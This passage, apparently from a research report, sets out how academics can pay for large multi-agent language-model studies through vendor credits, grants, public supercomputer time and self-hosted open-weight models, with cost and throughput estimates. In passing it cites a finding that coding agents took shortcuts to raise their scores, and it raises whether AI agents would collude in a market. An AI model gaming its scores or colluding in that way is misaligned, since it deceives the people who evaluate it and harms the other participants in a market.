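OpenAI received more than 13,000 applications in the first wave and planned a lottery for the first 10,000 seats, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). If every successful applicant filled all five seats, the lottery would satisfy about 2,000 applications, fewer than one in six.

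OpenAI then reduced the offer for new participants. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, researchers approved after 16 November receive three seats on the cheaper Plus plan for up to 12 months, while earlier awards keep their original terms. Plus costs $20 a month, so a seat is now worth $240 a year at list price. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, the plan doesn't include API usage.

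Two OpenAI offers are partial exceptions. On 28 October, OpenAI began offering promotional API credits to eligible Pro and Business subscribers, but not Plus subscribers, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The notes don't mention academic awards. In a limited preview, Plus and Pro subscribers can also use their ChatGPT allowance in participating apps, but a lab's own harness would first have to become one of those apps.

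OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* prohibits automatically extracting data, so a lab that uses a script to send its agents' prompts through a chat account and collect thousands of replies could get the account restricted. A researcher who wants to run a population through a subscription, as Goel and colleagues did with single agents, should ask OpenAI first. Researchers can safely use a free ChatGPT seat for help with writing the harness and the analysis code.

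### University allowances and foundation grants

Universities can provide small sums much faster. *API Access*, a page the University of Oxford no longer maintains, describes an exploratory allowance of up to $50 for OpenAI's API, valid for six months. The university aimed to respond within ten working days. Researchers had to pay for larger projects, and the centre that ran the scheme didn't provide other companies' APIs.

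Fifty dollars would pay for five pilots like Qian's. If calls were as short as Qian's, with no long reasoning before each answer, it would pay for about 367,000 calls to GPT-5.6 Luna, enough for three full runs with 1,000 agents and 100 rounds each. With 10,000-token prompts, it would pay for only 19 rounds of one such run.

Research credits can also help with a grant application. A researcher who has used them to measure how many tokens each call takes can tell a funder what the main study should cost, and can drop the idea early if the agents ignore the incentives.

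Foundations can give cash, which researchers can spend with any provider. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on interacting agents, so a population study can qualify without fitting a developer's research priorities. Its grants can also pay for what credits can't, such as hardware for open-weight models or access to a retired model at standard prices.

### Paying for mixed populations

The main programmes compare as follows.

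| Programme | Most a project can normally get | Wait | Higher rate limits | Works with several developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | $1,000 | Up to about 4.5 months | Separate request | No |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | $1,000 | Monthly review | Not part of the offer | No |
| Anthropic AI for Science | $20,000 | Monthly review | Not part of the offer | No |
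| Gemini Academic Program | No published amount | Monthly review | Included | No |
| Amazon's Agentic AI award | $70,000 cash and $50,000 in AWS credits | About three months after the deadline | Not part of the offer | Yes, with the cash |
| Oxford exploratory allowance | $50 | Up to ten working days | Not part of the offer | No |

A team that wants to put several companies' models in one population may need a credit award from each company. If three applications each had an independent 30% chance of success, all three would succeed less than 3% of the time.

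The awards may also arrive too far apart to be used together. Suppose a team applied to OpenAI and Anthropic on 1 October 2026 for a study that mixes an OpenAI model with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's next review was on 5 October. OpenAI's was in December, so its credits might not arrive until late January or February 2027, after Anthropic's planned retirement of Opus 4.5 on 22 January.

Teams can often avoid this problem because models differ widely in price. In a 1,000-agent run with long prompts, 500 Opus 5.5 agents cost $2,500 and 500 Luna agents cost $130. With Qian's short prompts, the same two groups cost about $125 and $7. A team could apply for credits for the expensive model, buy calls to the cheaper one and start as soon as the first award arrives.

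### Who chooses the research

A company that chooses who gets free credits makes some studies of its own products easier than others. Anthropic reserves the right to reject an application for any reason and doesn't explain its decisions. A company can influence what gets published by funding the questions it finds most interesting, even if it never suppresses critical results. If the weak incentives that Delaney and colleagues described also shape companies' grants, outside research could neglect harms that several firms' agents cause together.

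Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption from the usage policy. Someone without such a contact may be unable to run the same experiment, even with a grant. Anthropic's programme rules, updated in August 2026, require recipients of AI for Science credits to take part in research surveys and interviews and to let Anthropic use their names and photographs in its publicity. The terms give Anthropic no control over results, but some researchers may not want to advertise the company they are studying. Amazon's cash awards, by contrast, are unrestricted and can pay for work on other companies' models.

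Anthropic replies that anyone who doesn't get credits can buy them. This works well for small studies. Qian and Yao each paid for their own research, and a naming-game study costs less than many conference fees. It works poorly when one run costs $5,000, and it doesn't help researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its API, because they can neither receive credits nor buy them.

Researchers who pay for access aren't fully independent either. They have to follow the same usage policy, and if OpenAI suspends a safety researcher's account, the researcher has to appeal to OpenAI.

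There is little direct evidence on whether credit programmes bias research. Axios reports researchers' concerns that limited access can hamper independent evaluation, reproducibility and safety work, but these researchers mainly ask for model weights and training data, which no credit programme provides. Researchers do publish unflattering results about commercial models, such as Chen, Lau and colleagues' finding that coding agents took shortcuts to raise their scores. Such papers show that critical work is possible, but not which studies never began because a developer rejected an application for credits.

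Companies could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing the number of applications and awards for each topic. If journals also required authors to disclose free credits, reviewers could compare sponsored and unsponsored studies of the same model. A difference in findings wouldn't prove that the sponsor caused it, because researchers with different views may apply for different kinds of funding, but it would help reviewers decide what to investigate further.

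### Letting someone else allocate the credits

A developer could give a pool of credits to an outside body and let it choose the recipients. Some public programmes already distribute API credits. The developer would still decide how much to give and which models to include, but it couldn't reject a study because it disliked the question.

If 2,000 people applied for $1,000 grants each month and a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each application, the reviews would take 500 hours, about three full-time jobs. That is a lot of work for such small grants. A lottery among applicants who pass a basic check would be cheaper and would prevent anyone from favouring a topic. OpenAI has already planned a lottery for its free ChatGPT seats. Careful review makes more sense for awards of $20,000 or more, where a badly designed experiment wastes much more money.

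A developer could go further by guaranteeing every verified academic a fixed monthly allowance, with published rate limits and a list of reasons for suspending an account. An outside panel could hear appeals. These guarantees would help researchers plan long studies and protect them if their findings embarrassed the company. But the allowance would also attract fraud, which OpenAI already tries to prevent by checking applicants and their institutions. The developer would also have to reserve computing capacity that it could otherwise sell.

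Whoever allocates the credits would also have to choose between many small awards and a few large ones. A pool of $1 million could fund 1,000 grants of $1,000, each enough for a naming-game study but not for a long-prompt run on Opus 5.5. The same pool could instead fund five studies with forty such runs each. An outside body could reserve part of the pool for large studies and require the recipients to publish every prompt and reply, so that other researchers could re-analyse results they couldn't afford to produce.

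## Government computing grants and open-weight models

Governments also give researchers free computing, and their awards can be far larger than companies' research credits. Most public programmes award GPU-hours on a supercomputer, where one GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for an hour. Researchers can use these hours to run a downloaded open-weight model, but not to call a closed model such as Claude Opus 5.5, however large the award.

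The table shows the main terms for academics in late 2026. A node is one machine in a supercomputer and usually contains several GPUs.

| Programme | Award | Who can apply | Wait | Commercial API credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | No fixed size, up to 12 months | Researchers at US-based organisations | Up to three months, then one to three weeks for set-up | Some, from company donations |
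| UK AI Research Resource (AIRR), Gateway route | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months | UK-based researchers | About one month | No |
| AIRR, open access call (closed in July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | UK-based researchers in priority fields | At least five weeks | No |
| EuroHPC, AI for Science | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours over six months (2025 figures) | Researchers in the EU and associated countries | Up to one month after a cut-off date | No |
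| Canada's Resource Allocation Competition | Varies by project | Canadian faculty and their collaborators | About five months | None listed |

### Public programmes that offer API credits

NAIRR matches researchers with computing, data and models from US government agencies and companies. When its pilot began in 2024, OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society, according to FedScoop. The full amount would pay for about 96 studies of forty long-prompt runs each on GPT-5.6 Luna. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, also lists $20 million in credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud, where researchers can use OpenAI's models. Anthropic contributed Claude API access for ten researchers working on climate change, which wouldn't help with most studies of agent populations.

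These promises date from the pilot, so researchers may already have used much of the money. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) still listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the model services in January 2026, but Amazon's and Google's cloud contributions were paused. Proposals are at most three pages long, and reviewers consider them about once a month. A separate start-up award, decided within two weeks, lasts up to three months and would suit a pilot study. Recipients must make their research products public, so others should find it easier to re-analyse their results.

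NAIRR comes close to having an outside body distribute companies' credits, but the companies keep some influence. According to Dahan and colleagues, the committee that matches proposals to resources includes a representative of every provider. Applicants can hide their proposals from the companies if they ask only for government resources, but this option apparently isn't available to someone who wants OpenAI's credits to study OpenAI's models.

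In September 2026, NSF announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. The award pays for coordination, user support and a single application portal, but GPUs and API credits still have to come from elsewhere. The NAIRR pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, or roughly 30 a month, whereas Anthropic alone receives thousands of applications for research credits in a month.

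The UK's AI Security Institute offers more flexible support through its Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems aligned and under control. Its 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can get cloud computing and API credits as well as cash. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply, and the institute decides case by case what each project receives. For an expensive study of closed models, this is a better option than any of the supercomputer programmes, provided the study counts as alignment or control research.

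### Getting time on a supercomputer

The easiest British award to get is the Gateway route, described in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UKRI, the UK's public research funder. A staff member lightly reviews each application, and a partial lottery decides among good applications when capacity is short. UKRI prioritises first-time users. A team that has used over 90% of its hours can ask for another 50%, which would bring the total to 15,000.

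UKRI welcomes work on robustness, responsible AI and simulations, so a population study could qualify. But it also asks applicants how their project supports the government's industrial strategy or other priorities. A team studying whether trading agents fix prices could point to financial services, one of the strategy's sectors, but a study of how agents agree on an arbitrary letter would be harder to justify.

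Larger British awards are less suitable. *AI open access call* (2026) gave priority to fields such as fusion energy, medical research and AI for scientific discovery. The cloud credits in *Cloud access call* (2026), worth up to £400,000 per project, were only for small and medium-sized businesses. Both calls have closed. The UK's science department, DSIT (2026), planned to add a cloud service to AIRR, but it might not include closed models.

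EuroHPC is a European partnership that runs several supercomputers. Academics can apply at any time through its *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). Successful teams that apply by the 11 December 2026 cut-off should have access by 11 January 2027. The award sizes in the National Competence Centre in HPC's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025) amount to 80,000 to 360,000 GPU-hours, at four GPUs per node.

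EuroHPC's AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with support for AI projects, have faster routes. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises small awards within two working days, but EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* restrict that group of awards to industry and direct academics to the slower science call. Both routes are free.

Canada holds one large competition for computing time each year. The 2025 round closed on 4 November, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Resource Allocation Competition*. A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026) reports an award that began on 7 April. The project, on AI for dairy and poultry farming, received 558 processor core-years and 10 "RGU-years" of GPU time, together worth about 184,000 Canadian dollars. An RGU is a unit for comparing different GPUs. Each A100 on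 the machine allocated to the project counts as four RGUs, so the team received the equivalent of about 22,000 A100-hours. The next round closed on 3 November 2026, according to SHARCNET's *Press Releases*. If the timetable stays the same, a team that missed that deadline won't have a large allocation before spring 2028.

### How many runs an award buys

If a model handled input and output at the same speed, the number of agent turns in an award would be GPU-hours × 3,600 × tokens per second ÷ tokens per turn. In practice, models read faster than they write, because they can process a whole prompt at once but have to produce a reply one token at a time. A better formula is

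turns = H × 3,600 / (u / s_u + o / s_o)

where H is the number of GPU-hours, u and o are the input and output tokens in a turn, and s_u and s_o are the numbers of input and output tokens that one GPU can process per second. It assumes one call per turn and no cached input.

LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang software, published speeds for DeepSeek's large open-weight model in May 2025. With 2,000-token prompts, a server with eight H100 GPUs could process 52,300 input tokens or generate 22,300 output tokens per second. That is about 6,540 input or 2,790 output tokens per second for each GPU.

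A turn with 10,000 input and 500 output tokens therefore takes

10,000 / 6,540 + 500 / 2,790 = 1.71 GPU-seconds.

The run of 1,000 agents and 100 rounds has 100,000 such turns and takes about 47 GPU-hours, 42 of them spent processing prompts. A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover about 210 such runs.

Few academic teams would reach the published speed, because LMSYS used 96 GPUs, specialised software and enough requests to keep the GPUs busy. Longer prompts also slow a model down, and the prompts in the example are five times as long as those in the test. The table therefore includes a more cautious estimate at one-tenth of the published speed.

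| Award | Runs at the published speed | Runs at one-tenth of that speed |
|---|---|---|
| AIRR Gateway, 10,000 GPU-hours | 210 | 21 |
| Smallest AIRR open access award, 50,000 GPU-hours | 1,050 | 105 |
| Smallest EuroHPC science award, 80,000 GPU-hours | 1,690 | 169 |

The European figure assumes GPUs as fast as H100s, and some of EuroHPC's machines have slower ones.

The number of runs an award covers depends heavily on the software. Estimating how often an outcome occurs to within 10 percentage points takes up to 96 runs. One Gateway award covers them if the team reaches at least 46% of the published speed. At one-tenth of the published speed, the team would need almost five awards. The team could run a short pilot on the actual machine to see which speed is closer to its own.

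Efficiency also determines whether self-hosting saves money. Suppose a lab without a grant can rent GPUs for $2 an hour. One run would cost $95 at the published speed and $950 at a tenth of it, compared with $260 on GPT-5.6 Luna. The lab would have to reach about 37% of the published speed to match Luna's price.

Small populations are especially inefficient on large GPUs. A 24-agent naming game sends only 24 prompts at a time, which leaves most of the hardware's capacity unused. Running forty games at once sends up to 960 prompts at a time and could take little longer than running one.

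### What self-hosting fixes

Once a lab has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw them, so the lab can return to the same model when reviewers ask for another control. Other researchers with suitable hardware can repeat the study years later. The original team should keep a copy of the weights and publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, so that others can confirm they have the same weights.

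Researchers who host a model themselves control its sampling settings, including the temperature, which users can no longer change on recent Claude models. They can also see the probability of every possible next token, which is unavailable for many closed models. Flint and colleagues needed these probabilities for their table of agents' choices.

Researchers who run open-weight models themselves face no provider rate limit, but their hardware limits how fast a study can run. On eight GPUs, the example run would take about 6 hours at the published speed and 59 hours at one-tenth of that speed. The same run takes at least 8 hours on Opus 5.5 with Anthropic's lowest standard account. A lab with a few GPUs may therefore wait longer than one that pays for API calls, though it has no monthly spending cap.

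Teams that use public supercomputers can also face some of the uncertainty of depending on a provider. Projects in the *AI open access call* have usage quotas, and the government can pause their access for urgent national work. A pause is less serious than a model's retirement, because the team can resume with the same weights.

### What self-hosting adds

Someone has to install the model, connect it to the harness and, if it runs slowly, find out why. This can take weeks, and the work may not transfer to another machine. Isambard-AI's chips combine an Nvidia GPU with an Arm processor, which can't run programs compiled for the more common Intel and AMD processors. Zenith, the other AIRR machine, was a joint project with AMD, so software written for Nvidia GPUs may need changes to run there.

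Supercomputer users submit a job to a shared queue, wait for enough GPUs to become free, and lose them when the job reaches its time limit, often about a day. With a 24-hour limit, the 59-hour run would need three jobs and might have to wait before each one. The harness would have to save checkpoints, as it does when an API spending cap interrupts a run.

The largest models also need a lot of memory. The weights take up roughly

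number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, or weights, so at two bytes each it needs 16 gigabytes of memory and fits on one good GPU. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion and needs 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. Seven of Isambard-AI's 96-gigabyte GPUs would hold the weights but leave almost no memory for anything else, so a team would need at least eight.

Besides the memory for its weights, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 kilobytes for each token it is processing, or 0.7 gigabytes for an agent's 10,000-token prompt. Once the weights are loaded, eight GPUs have room for fewer than 140 such prompts, so 1,000 agents would have to run in about eight groups. Sixteen GPUs could hold all the prompts at once and keep the agents' histories between rounds instead of processing them again, which is how self-hosted models get the benefit of cached input. With nine-tenths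 of the input already in memory, a run would take about 9 GPU-hours at the published speed instead of 47.

A Gateway team needs this capacity early in its award. The 10,000 GPU-hours would keep about five GPUs running day and night for three months, but the model can't run on five. With eight, the team needs 52 days of continuous use, out of about 91, to use all the hours. Two months of installation and debugging would leave too little time for that.

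Paying a hosting company for calls to an open-weight model avoids most of this work. At the price Choi and colleagues recorded for Qwen3-235B, the example's billion input tokens would cost $71. The lab gives up some control over settings and software. Hosts can also drop the model, as Favreau and colleagues found, but the lab can still run the weights itself.

### Simulations with up to a million agents

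*OASIS* (2024) simulated social networks modelled on X and Reddit with up to a million agents. Its main simulations used Llama 3 8B, which is small enough to run on one GPU. The agents read posts selected by a recommendation system, then decided whether to post, comment or share. *OASIS* reproduced the spread of information, group polarisation and herd behaviour. Larger groups of agents produced more varied and more helpful opinions.

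*AgentSociety* (2025) simulated daily life in a city with more than 10,000 agents and about 5 million interactions. The agents had jobs, needs and social relationships, and moved around the city. In a separate test, members of the same research group had 30,000 agents interact faster than real time on 24 A800 GPUs, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market. A simulated day therefore took less than 24 hours, or under 576 GPU-hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPU-hours would cover at least 17 simulated days.

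These projects show that academics can study very large agent populations without a frontier developer's help. They kept computing needs down partly by using small models or limiting how much each agent did. If a million agents had prompts and replies as short as Qian's, one round on DeepSeek's large model would take about 21 GPU-hours at the published speed, and 100 rounds would fit in a Gateway award. With 10,000-token prompts and 500-token replies, a run of 100 rounds would take about 47,000 GPU-hours. Forty such runs would take about 1.9 million GPU-hours, more than the largest AIRR award.

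Small models may also not show the behaviour that researchers want to study. The agents in Qian's earlier small-model experiment ignored their incentives, and running a million like them would only measure that behaviour more precisely.

### Who has the hardware

Many academics can run small open-weight models but not the largest ones. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Respondents typically had access to one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and about two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at 3 out of 5 or lower. The survey is small and two years old, and researchers unhappy with their computing may have been more likely to respond. Still, eight GPUs is roughly the minimum for running DeepSeek-V3, so most of these researchers would have needed a smaller model or outside help.

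Public machines fill only part of the gap. The NAIRR systems that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 had 1,360 H100-generation GPUs in total, and they also serve researchers outside NAIRR. Isambard-AI has 5,448, but demand for it is high. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that young companies asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Running every GPU in Isambard-AI nonstop for a year would supply about 48 million. Some applicants may have asked for more than they needed, but academics still face competition for the same machine.

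Access also varies by country. A researcher in Britain can apply to AIRR and, for some older machines, to EuroHPC. A researcher in a country with neither a national programme nor an association with the EU may have only their university's GPUs, a rented server or a hosting company. Researchers don't need the developer's permission to use open-weight models, but they still need hardware to run them.

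### How far open-weight models lag behind

The main objection to using open-weight models is that they aren't the frontier models that companies deploy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In the timetable from the section on retirement, a team spends its first eight months on a pilot and on getting funding. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model as capable as the frontier model the team started with should be available before the main runs begin.

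The objection largely doesn't apply to questions about capability in general, because a researcher can wait four months and then run the experiment as often as the hardware allows. Open-weight models are also worth studying for their own sake, since companies and individuals use them to build agents that will interact with other agents.

The lag can be longer than four months in practice, because Epoch AI's figure is for the best open-weight models, which are often too large for one server. For a lab with two GPUs, the relevant lag is between the frontier and the best model that fits on those GPUs.

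Two models with the same capability can also behave differently in a group. Capability scores measure how well a model solves problems, but the results of a population study may depend on which word the model tends to choose, how readily it follows a majority or how it reacts to being cheated. De Marzo and colleagues found large differences even between two snapshots from the same company. If a regulator asks whether Claude agents would collude in a market, an experiment with DeepSeek agents can show that collusion is possible, but not whether Claude agents would do it, even if the two models were equally capable.

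A few runs on the closed model can reveal a large difference from the open-weight results. Suppose 95% of a team's open-weight runs end in cooperation and the rest in collapse. The team then spends $1,000 in research credits on four short-prompt runs of 1,000 Opus 5.5 agents, and all four collapse. If Opus populations also collapsed in only 5% of runs, four collapses out of four would happen less than once in 100,000 attempts. The team would learn much less from four runs that all ended in cooperation, because that would happen nearly a third of the time even if Opus populations collapsed in a quarter of runs.

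Studies of mixed populations depend even more on access to closed models. Three open-weight and three closed models form 15 pairs, and 12 of those include at least one closed model. GPU-hours alone would cover only the other three. The 12 include every pair of closed models from rival companies, and Hammond and colleagues worry that developers won't test such models together.

A study can combine granted GPU time with a commercial API, but doing so is awkward. In the 1,000-agent example, replacing half the agents with Opus 5.5 would add $2,500 in API charges to each run, which a GPU grant doesn't cover. The supercomputer also has to allow internet connections, and its GPUs may sit idle while the harness waits for Anthropic's replies. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, 500 Opus agents need at least 2.5 minutes per round, so 100 rounds would occupy eight GPUs for more than four hours, or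 at least 33 GPU-hours. The open-weight half of the population needs only about 24 GPU-hours at the published speed. The team could avoid some of the idle time by running several mixed populations at once, but they would all share the same API rate limit.
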